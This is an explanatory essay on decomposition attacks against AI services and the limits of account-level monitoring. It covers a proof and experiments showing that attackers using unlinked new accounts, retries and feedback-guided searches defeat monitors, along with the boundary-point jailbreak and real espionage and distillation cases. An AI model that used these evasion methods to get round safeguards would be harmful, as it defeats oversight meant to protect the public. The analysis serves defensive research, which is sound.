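Sun and colleagues argue in an August 2026 paper that the failure has a deeper cause than weak monitors. They consider an attacker who can open accounts that the service cannot link and can retry blocked requests. They prove that, against this attacker, even a monitor that understands every request perfectly must either let many attacks succeed or refuse many innocent users who need the same help.

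### Who can combine the answers

The proof depends on the difference between the requests a service can link and the answers an attacker can combine. Sun and colleagues define a linkable group as a set of requests that the service can connect, such as those from one account. They define an access coalition as a party that can collect all the answers it receives in one place. A coalition may use many accounts, and several unrelated people may share an account. The service can observe only the linkable groups, even though an attack's success depends on the coalitions.

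Suppose three new accounts ask the company chatbot one question each, about factory shifts, freight and advertising. The accounts might belong to three clerks who each need one answer for their work, or to one employee who is combining the answers to work out the launch date. The wording, order, timing and accounts can be identical in both cases, so any monitor will make the same decisions in both. If it allows all three questions, the launch date leaks only in the second case.

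The monitor can't tell these cases apart by examining draft answers, suspicion scores or the model's internal activity, because these all come from the same requests and would be the same in both cases. The service needs independent evidence, such as proof of who holds each account or a record of what people do with the answers.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined fake identities in networks where computers store copies of one another's files. Several copies protect a file only if they are on different machines, so each computer needs to know that the others are separate. It could send them all a hard puzzle at the same moment, and a machine pretending to be five would have to solve five at once, but a machine with five times the power of the weakest honest one could do that. If the puzzles arrive at different times, a single machine can solve them one after another and claim as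 many identities as it likes. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones also fails, because once enough fakes are accepted, they can vouch for any number of others.

Douceur concluded that large networks cannot realistically prevent such fake identities without a trusted central authority. An AI company can act as that authority, for example by checking passports, so his result doesn't rule out a defence. But it suggests that puzzles and similar tests only add work for each extra identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that even a trusted authority needs a way to limit each party to one identity, and that Douceur did not offer a method.

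### The cost of blocking without knowing who is attacking

Suppose the attacker gets one attempt at each question, and innocent users and attackers all use new accounts. While the employee asks the three questions, 40 innocent people ask about shifts, 10 about freight and 25 about advertising. The monitor cannot tell the employee's freight question from the other ten. If it refuses the employee's question with probability one half, it must refuse each of the others with the same probability, so it refuses five innocent people on average.

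The monitor can stop the attack by withholding any one of the three answers, and withholding the freight answer affects the fewest innocent people. Refusing every freight question stops the attack for certain but also blocks ten of the 75 matched benign requests, or 13%. If the monitor refuses freight questions only half the time, it blocks five benign requests and the attack succeeds half the time.

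Sun and colleagues extend this argument to many tasks. Let D be the number of matched benign requests for the cheapest piece of each task, added up over all the tasks that the service wants to protect. Let B be the number of matched benign requests that the service is willing to refuse on average. Stopping every task with probability x costs at least Dx refusals, so x can be at most B/D. The lowest possible attack success rate is therefore

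max(0, 1 − B/D)

Better protection always means refusing more innocent users because the monitor cannot target its refusals at the attacker. A monitor can achieve the best possible trade-off by making one random decision for the whole campaign, with a set probability of refusing every request for the chosen pieces and otherwise refusing none. Deciding separately for each task would give more chances to an attacker who needs only one success.

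Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 tasks with 11,393 matched benign requests. Even if a service blocked only the piece of each task that matched the fewest benign requests, stopping every attack would mean refusing 1,998 benign requests, or 17.54%. A service that refused only 1% of benign requests, or about 114, could stop about 6% of attacks.

The formula assumes each innocent request matches a piece of only one task. If tasks share pieces, one refusal can protect several tasks. When Sun and colleagues made 80% of the pieces shared, the loss from stopping every attack fell from 17.54% to 13.41%.

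### When newcomers stand out

The service can reduce the inconvenience to legitimate users much further if it can recognise its regular users. Suppose all legitimate questions about freight come from the logistics department's long-standing account. The service can refuse the first freight question from each account and answer later ones. This inconveniences the logistics department once, but stops an attacker who asks only once from a new account.

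In the most favourable grouping that Sun and colleagues tested, such a rule cut attack success to zero while refusing about 0.8% of matched benign requests (91 of 11,393), or one per task. When every innocent user also came through a new account, the same protection required refusing 17.54% of benign requests.

Real users would probably fall between these extremes. Sun and colleagues also assigned innocent requests to accounts at random and allowed the service to refuse 1% of those requests. The median attack success rate was 80%, and nine in ten random assignments gave a rate between 36% and 91%.

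Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe online communities in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. This can keep people cooperating even when anyone can easily return under a new name, but honest newcomers are treated poorly too. An attacker who plans ahead can also get through this period by using each account for ordinary questions before asking the one they want answered.

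### What retries cost

Now suppose anyone can retry a refused request, up to R attempts in total. To withhold an answer from an attacker, the service must refuse all R attempts. It must also refuse all R attempts from innocent people who need that answer, since it still cannot tell them from attackers.

Let d be the share of innocent users who need the cheapest piece of some task. Stopping a share x of attacks means refusing dx of these users every time, which produces Rdx refusals per innocent user. The refused users also send R requests instead of one, which raises the total number of requests per user to 1 + (R − 1)dx. The share of innocent requests refused is therefore

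b = Rdx / [1 + (R − 1)dx]

Solving for x gives the lowest attack success rate, which is 1 − x, or zero if that is negative:

1 − b / (d[R − (R − 1)b])

With b at 1% and d at 0.0506, attackers succeed about 80% of the time with one attempt, 90% with two and 99% with sixteen. Retries also help attackers in the favourable case, where the rule that stopped every attack with a 0.8% refusal rate now has to refuse newcomers repeatedly. With refusals limited to 1%, attackers succeed 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

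Part of this rise comes from how the formula counts harm. Someone who asks about freight sixteen times and never gets an answer counts as sixteen refusals, but has arguably suffered only one failure. Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts each such person once. The lowest attack success rate is then 1 − f/d regardless of the number of retries, where f is the share of innocent users who never get an answer. If the service lets f reach 1%, attackers succeed about 80% of the time.

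Retries therefore do the most damage to a monitor whose decisions vary with the wording or the account. If a monitor always refused the freight question, however it was worded, an attacker would gain nothing by rewording it, but the logistics clerk would never get an answer either.

### What each side learns from a refusal

An attacker can learn from allow/block feedback which ways of asking get through. Suppose a task has three pieces, and the attacker's best combination of wording and account gets through half the time. With one attempt at each piece, the attacker gets all three 12.5% of the time (0.5³). With five independent attempts at each, that rises to 91%. Finding a better method can matter more than having extra tries, because an attacker whose method gets through 10% of the time would get all three pieces only 7% of the time, even with five attempts at each.

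Sun and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use feedback alone to find an effective method. Their simulated attacker used Thompson sampling, a standard way to choose between options with unknown success rates. The attacker keeps a range of plausible success rates for each method, draws one value from each range, and tries the method with the highest value. Promising methods are tried more often, but the others are still tried occasionally. Across 3,072 simulated settings, this attacker had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who always used the same method and 99.8% for one who knew all the true success rates in advance.

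The service learns much less from its own refusals, because nothing in the exchange reveals whether the person it refused was an attacker. The clerk and the employee may each rephrase the freight question or give up. Image classifiers leaked their similarity limits through refusals in the same way, and their owners didn't learn who was attacking.

But the 99.4% figure comes from a simulation in which the monitor is in the same clean state at the start of every attempt. An attacker can therefore study the monitor without making later attempts harder, though earlier failures did have that effect against TwinGate.

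### Testing ten policies

For the main experiment, Sun and colleagues generated about 500 programming tasks with forbidden cybersecurity aims and ran them only in a closed test environment. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it outright and the attacker's own model could not complete it alone. The attacker's model also had to be able to split the task into pieces that the protected service answered, and the combined answers had to pass an automatic test of the complete task. This left 262 tasks, 91 of which had at least ten matched benign requests for every piece.

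The researchers made the matched benign requests by having language models rewrite the attacker's requests for innocent settings. They kept a rewrite only if the service's answer passed the same tests as the answer to the original. They then treated each version in turn as the attacker's, so a monitor could not succeed by recognising the style of the original requests.

They compared no defence, eight monitors that a service could deploy, and an exact ledger that knows which piece of which task every request provides. Each had to refuse at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of ordinary background requests. They set the thresholds on separate tasks, then tested every policy on 21 tasks from the original collection and 23 from unfamiliar families. Some policies broke the limits in these tests:

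| Policy | Attack success, main test | Matched benign requests refused | Attack success, unfamiliar tasks | Matched benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern filter, no memory | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted sequential monitor | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
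| Language model with task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Exact ledger for all traffic | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

The sequential monitor did best within the limits on the main test, but 97.6% of attacks still succeeded. On unfamiliar tasks, it stopped nearly all attacks, but only by refusing almost two-thirds of the matched benign requests. No deployable monitor within the limits brought attack success below 99% on these tasks. Poorly chosen thresholds explain only part of these high success rates. When Sun and colleagues chose the best threshold using the test results, the lowest attack success rate at 1% was 96.3%.

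The monitors failed because they refused attackers and innocent users almost equally often. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the unfamiliar tasks, the median monitor refused the attacker's requests 1.03 times as often as matched benign ones.

The exact ledger's results show that understanding requests better would help little. When it pooled all traffic, it stopped every attack but refused 22% of matched benign requests on the main test. Some of those refusals happened because it had to decide before later requests arrived. With hindsight, it could have stopped the same attacks while refusing about 17%. When it kept a separate record for each account, it refused no benign requests but stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new account for every piece of the attack. A hypothetical monitor that could also identify who would combine the answers stopped every attack without refusing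 any benign requests.

### How fair was the retest?

The results for TwinGate and the clustering monitor are weak evidence of how well the original systems work. Sun and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter model as the judge in four monitors, including the clustering one, because running a 35-billion-parameter model would have cost too much. The judge also read only the first 400 characters of each request. The matched benign requests began with a long passage of invented background, so the actual request came after the cutoff in 2,488 of 2,491 test cases. TwinGate read only the first 64 tokens, less than 5% of a typical request.

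When Sun and colleagues removed the invented opening from the requests, the scores separated the attacker's original requests from matched benign ones about as well as chance. They also gave TwinGate up to 512 tokens of each request. It then detected more of the requests that provided a piece of a task, but almost all its similarity scores were above 0.999, so no threshold could stop attacks within the limits.

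These checks make the general conclusion more believable, but they don't show how well the clustering monitor would work if it were given a stronger judge and whole requests. The exact ledger is better evidence because it doesn't depend on reading text.

The experiment also builds in its most important assumption, that nothing in the text can consistently identify the attacker. Sun and colleagues ensured this by rotating the attacker's role among matched requests. They could therefore measure how well monitors perform under that assumption, but not how often real attackers manage to write requests that don't identify them.

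### How common are innocent requests for the same help?

Language models wrote all the matched benign requests, so nobody knows how many real users ask for the pieces of these attacks. The results depend heavily on that number. When the unfamiliar tasks had one matched benign request for each of the attacker's requests, the sequential monitor stayed within the limits and cut attack success to 40% after one attempt and 84% after five. With about twelve for each, every monitor within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

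If an attack needs a piece that no innocent user wants, the service can refuse that piece without harming anyone. Some steps in making a weapon may be pieces of this kind, but ordinary programming help is unlikely to be.

A company might also accept a high refusal rate among a very small group. In one simulated traffic stream, only 0.061% of innocent requests matched a piece of an attack. An exact ledger that refused a quarter of those matches would refuse about 155 out of every million innocent requests. Sun and colleagues argue against judging monitors by this overall rate, because adding unrelated traffic makes any monitor look harmless without stopping more attacks. The refusals would also fall mainly on people such as security engineers, who may need this kind of help every day.

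### Are new accounts free?

New accounts cost money, but a short attack needs few of them. With no defence, the attacks on the unfamiliar tasks used 3.45 requests on average, each from a new account. Most services make new users confirm a phone number by text message. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), fraudulent confirmation cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. At those prices, the phone numbers for one attack would cost about $0.90 in the United States or $17 in Japan. An AI company may also ask for a payment card, which would raise the cost.

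Attackers already run large networks of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and replaced those that Anthropic banned. It also mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers, so accounts did not correspond to single users.

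Anthropic could still connect accounts through shared payment methods, matching traffic patterns and other technical data. But those companies exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude, which left far more evidence than four questions from four accounts would.

### Why earlier tests looked better

The clustering monitor and TwinGate did much better in their developers' tests because the attackers in those tests left traces that innocent users did not. Brown and colleagues write that their monitor helps when the pieces of an attack leave enough repeated, related evidence to form a cluster. In their test, probably few innocent users needed the same security work as the attacker.

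TwinGate also benefited when attackers kept pursuing the same goal, because their failed attempts collected in one part of its store. In the test by Sun and colleagues, innocent users filled that part with similar requests, so a match with an earlier request did little to identify attackers.

The two sets of results are compatible. A monitor that reads across accounts can catch attackers who reuse material, ask for unusual things or pursue one goal through many similar requests. The proof applies to attackers who ask only for help that innocent users also want, in words those users might choose, from accounts that look like theirs. Attackers probably have to work harder to blend in this well, but the experiment doesn't measure how much harder.

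### Ways out

A service can avoid this result by obtaining evidence that isn't in the requests or by making the attack harder to carry out. Sun and colleagues list several ways to do this.

Identity checks can show the service that one person holds all three accounts, so it can put the questions about shifts, freight and advertising in the same record. The person doesn't necessarily have to give a name, because some cryptographic credentials let people prove, for example, that they hold only one account without revealing who they are. But three colleagues with verified accounts could still share their answers, and people can rent out access to accounts that passed the checks. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally sells access to leading American models in China.

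A deposit of $100 per account would raise the cost of the average attack above to about $345. That might deter a curious amateur, but not a criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars, and it would also keep out many innocent people. Penalizing refused requests, for example by making people wait a day after each one, is easier on innocent users because most of them rarely get a refusal. But this works only if the attacker can't avoid the wait by opening another account.

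Delaying a ban, as Chen and colleagues suggested for image classifiers, slows down an attacker who is learning by trial and error, but one who needs only four answers will have them before the ban. The service could instead hold back an answer while it checks who wants it and why, which may be acceptable for a few sensitive requests but not for ordinary conversation. Waiting can also bring evidence that the service would otherwise never get. For example, if a company reports a break-in, investigators can trace which answers the intruder used, and the service learns which of its decisions were wrong.

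One defence is to limit how people can use answers. Instead of telling the logistics clerk when the freight leaves, the chatbot could book the lorries itself and confirm only that it had done so. The clerk's work would get done, but the employee would have no date to combine with the other answers. Similarly, a coding agent could test for security flaws only on systems the customer has proved they own, and keep the results inside a restricted environment. These limits suit agents that carry out tasks better than chatbots that explain things, because a user can copy an explanation and use it elsewhere.

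## What do AI companies do in practice, and what has it caught?

AI companies already collect some of the evidence that the text of a request can't provide. They verify some customers' identities, keep records of account activity, and sometimes link accounts that share payment details or computers. Their policies and safety reports describe fairly clearly which safeguards use this history, but are much vaguer about how well it works.

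### Which safeguards have a memory?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards on a model released in September that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. A fast classifier first checks whether messages concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If they do, a second model reads the exchange and blocks replies that break OpenAI's rules. For some riskier uses, more classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the reply while another check runs.

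OpenAI also judges accounts. When an account passes a risk threshold, automated systems and sometimes a person examine it more closely. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can count against it. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, restrict what it can do or ban it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model also refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and the monitors read more context. The model may therefore refuse a request from one account that it would answer from another. A refusal probably gives an attacker less information than a ban, because either the wording or the account might have caused it.

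Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a similar combination. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead, and the user is told. At launch in June, this happened in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. The classifiers slow attackers down, and the stored history is meant to reveal those who keep trying.

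As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models subject to the 30-day retention rule, including the newest, Fable 5.2. Automated systems review the stored prompts and replies for misuse that is visible only across many requests.

| Safeguard | What it judges together | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's real-time monitor | Messages in a conversation | Before or during the reply |
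| OpenAI's account review | An account's activity | After the account passes a risk threshold |
| OpenAI's stricter refusals | A request and the account's risk level | Before the reply |
| Anthropic's real-time classifiers | Probably the conversation so far | Before or during the reply |
| Anthropic's review of stored data | Requests across sessions and accounts | After the reply |

The entry for Anthropic's classifiers is an inference from its published research. Both companies name attacks spread over several accounts as a threat, but their descriptions don't establish that they block such attacks in real time, before a short one is over. It is reasonable to guess that they sometimes refuse a request because of what other accounts have just asked, as Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor does.

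Technical limits can also prevent a monitor from connecting requests. OpenAI has a separate monitor that checks whether AI agents are exceeding their instructions. Some API requests have no lasting conversation ID, so this monitor can check each one but can't link them into a sequence or pause the conversation.

### A search that took 660,000 requests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI safeguards, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* in February 2026. The paper reports that automated probing defeated two leading classifiers that guard against biological misuse when no one acted on the account's history. The only feedback the attack used was whether the service blocked each request. Defeating Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers took about 660,000 requests and $330, and defeating OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 took about 800,000 requests and $210.

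The institute then scored answers to harmful questions that the search had not used, checking for specific technical details. Against Anthropic's system, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when the testers also improved their prompting. The average score against OpenAI's system was 75.6%. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Constitutional Classifiers and found only one fully successful method.

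Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that their attack triggers many flags, which would probably get an ordinary account banned. The attack defeated OpenAI's classifiers, but the accounts used were exempt from bans, so the test didn't include every defense a real attacker would face.

This is a very favourable case for memory because the attacker has to collect refusals to learn from them. Suppose the service blocked one request in ten, or 66,000 in the attack on Anthropic's classifiers. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per request, an innocent user would have to send 66 million requests to get that many refusals. Even a crude count of refusals would distinguish the attacker from the innocent user. The launch-date questions are a much harder case because they took only three requests and drew no refusals.

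UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would stop the attack, because the attack is a general way of searching for weaknesses rather than a single trick that a company can patch. The institute recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. Banning an account after repeated flags is one simple form.

But bans on single accounts might not cost the attacker much. If the service banned each account after 20 refusals, an attacker with 66,000 refusals would need 3,300 accounts. At the average US price of 26 cents for a fraudulent phone confirmation, the accounts would add about $860 to the $330 bill. If a monitor could detect the same search continuing on a new account, the service could ban that account much sooner, so the attacker would need many more accounts.

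The service also has to act quickly. Davies and colleagues date the OpenAI test to November 6 and 7, 2025, so the search may have taken no more than two days. Once the attacker has found a method that works on many questions, using it takes only a few requests, which could come from an account with a clean history. Stored records are still useful then, because the company can use them to study the search and try to block the method it produced.

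Few people could carry out this attack today. The institute needed months to develop it, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with help. The institute has withheld some details, and both companies have added countermeasures.

### What have the companies caught?

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers split the intrusions into small technical tasks and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, so this was partly a decomposition attack.

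Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them. The attackers had already broken into a few of their targets. It is not clear how long they had been using Claude by then. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second, which probably made the campaign easier to notice and investigate.

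Copying a model on a large scale leaves even more evidence. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, including MiniMax, had copied Claude through false accounts. Anthropic identified MiniMax through technical data about the requests and the computers that sent them, then compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public plans for new products.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But MiniMax had already collected many answers, and Anthropic could not get them back by banning it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

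Google described a smaller attempt in February 2026, in which someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to make it reveal its reasoning. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russia-linked espionage campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that the hackers had compromised hotel Wi-Fi providers and redirected travellers to computers the hackers controlled. Anthropic matched the activity to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In this case too, harm had occurred before Anthropic disclosed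 that it had stopped the operation.

Other cases in the same report involved less powerful groups. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions Chinese undergraduates who produced software exploits, and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters.

It's hard to know how much stateful monitoring helped catch these cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company finds suspicious activity through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. If a partner supplies the first clue, we learn little from the case about whether a monitor would have noticed the attack. Stored conversations may still help investigators work out what the attacker did and find their other accounts.

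We also can't calculate recall from these cases, because nobody knows how many attacks the companies missed. Martin notes that Anthropic's September report gives no overall figures for the misuse the company detects. The published cases are probably unusual, too, because espionage campaigns and mass copying involve many requests and often have victims or other outside evidence. A company might never notice someone who collected a few ordinary answers and used them elsewhere.

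### Bans and the people they hit

OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. The problem is worse when one account serves many people. Suppose a business builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models and has 10,000 innocent users, each with a 0.1% chance of passing the risk threshold in a month. About ten will pass it, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%. If OpenAI banned the whole account whenever any user passed the threshold, it would ban almost every reseller of this size within a month.

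OpenAI therefore lets such businesses attach a safety identifier to each request, so it can act against one user instead of the whole business. This works if the business is honest and can recognise its users. A dishonest reseller could give the same person a new identifier for every request, just as an attacker can open new accounts.

OpenAI may also close a banned user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to *Our commitment to community safety*, a company statement republished by The AI Brief. This makes evasion harder, but someone whom OpenAI wrongly links to an attacker could lose every account they have.

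Account history is especially useful for detecting people who steal a legitimate customer's login, because the account looks trustworthy but the thief may use it at unusual times or for unusual work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse has involved stolen credentials, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Closing the account would stop the thief but also cut off the customer.

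### Letting verified users do more

Blocking sensitive requests from everyone is simpler than working out who is dangerous, but it also stops legitimate work. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing, in which security professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission. It expects to keep doing this until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate. Anthropic also blocks a large share of lower-risk requests as a safety margin. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found in its own testing that the safeguards stopped security professionals from doing routine work that would not help an attacker.

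OpenAI's tests give some idea of how often safeguards block benign requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, but it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%.

Verified access reduces refusals of legitimate work for people who qualify. In OpenAI's tests of defensive cybersecurity work, Astra with default access completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a security flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, the access programme for verified defenders, it completed 92%. Approved users still face monitoring and some firm limits.

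Daybreak Blue supplies the kind of outside evidence that Sun and colleagues recommend, so the service can refuse an anonymous request but answer the same request from a verified user. It still has to refuse legitimate users who can't or won't prove who they are, and anyone who steals a verified account gets more access than an ordinary account gives. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on extra account security.

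### Who keeps the history?

Many businesses had contracts under which an AI company kept none of their prompts or replies. In June 2026, Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule removed that option for its strongest models. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models under this rule, and that Microsoft restricted how its own staff used them.

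Anthropic justified the rule by pointing to attacks that are visible only across many requests, such as state-sponsored espionage and jailbreak attempts that use hundreds of variations of a prompt. To address privacy concerns, it restricts who can read flagged conversations and records each reading in a tamper-proof log. It also says it won't use the data to train models.

These controls limit who reads the data, but a customer may not be allowed to share it at all. The storage period is also open to question. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic has argued for keeping data for a meaningful period, but not for 30 days specifically. A shorter period would protect privacy better and still allow monitoring to catch a two-day search, but a patient attacker could more easily wait it out.

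A company can also store less information but keep it longer. The website MPG ONE reports that Anthropic keeps flagged consumer chats for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. Such scores take little space and reveal less than the conversations. But they would help against a patient attacker only if the attacker's requests looked suspicious when they arrived.

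OpenAI normally keeps API logs for up to 30 days, though approved customers can have their content excluded from them. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety checks for customers with no-retention contracts judged each interaction separately. The contracts gave these customers more privacy but left the monitor with no history of their earlier interactions.

Both companies have since developed ways to monitor history that the customer holds. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can store the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including large banks.

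OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, previewed in August, also lets customers hold the data. But OpenAI receives a limited warning, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the customer. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversations if it wants to appeal.

Sending warnings to the customer works well if someone has stolen an employee's login, because the customer wants to catch the thief, but badly if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems would still apply, and customers with special privacy terms are easier to identify than people with throwaway accounts. But a front company could pass the initial checks and then ignore the warnings.

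Separate stores may also make it harder to connect the parts of an attack that runs through several customers' accounts. If the freight question came from one company's account and the advertising question from another's, neither account's history would look suspicious. Passing only warnings to a central monitor wouldn't help, because neither account would produce one. To connect the requests, the monitor would need some way to compare them without revealing their contents.

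For now, some customers can avoid having a stored history. As of November 2026, Anthropic was offering eligible businesses temporary use of Fable 5.2 with no data retention while it introduced the new system, though the real-time classifiers still applied. OpenAI reserves the right to end a customer's no-retention terms for particular models if it needs to investigate severe risks, after giving written notice. Innocent businesses need that notice to protect their own clients, but it also gives a business that is misusing the model a chance to leave.

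### Looking at groups instead of people

A company can also study traffic without having staff read individual conversations. Anthropic introduced Clio for this in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and Clio groups similar summaries. It also describes each group and removes those with too few users or conversations. Staff can then read the descriptions to see what people use Claude for.

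Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. The number of similar requests revealed the pattern, so no single request had to look dangerous. Clio could probably help find other large campaigns in the same way, including ones a company had not thought to look for.

Clio would be much less useful against a small attack. The minimum group size stops staff from singling out an unusual person, so it would also hide an attacker who sends four unusual requests. If the four requests are ordinary, Clio would put them in large groups of innocent ones. A lower minimum might reveal more small attacks, but it would also expose more about innocent users. Clio also relies on a model to remove private details, so a mistake in a summary could reveal something the minimum group size was meant to hide.

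### When attackers go elsewhere

An attacker who loses access to one model can try another. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company can monitor or ban them. In Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, the best open models did some harmful tasks as well alone as with a safeguarded model's help.

Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from helping people find security flaws that only the strongest models can find, but let it help with flaws that other widely available models can already find. Its draft scale for jailbreak severity uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, as an example. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

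Attackers can also split their questions between companies. If the employee asked one company's chatbot about factory shifts and another's about freight, neither company would have the full history, even if it identified its own users perfectly. After Anthropic disrupts an operation, it shares intelligence with other companies and authorities, which can help them recognise the same attackers or infrastructure. But a company would have no reason to report an ordinary question about freight. To catch this attack, the companies would have to compare conversations, including those of innocent users, before they suspected anyone. That would be much harder to reconcile with their privacy promises than sharing details of a known attacker.
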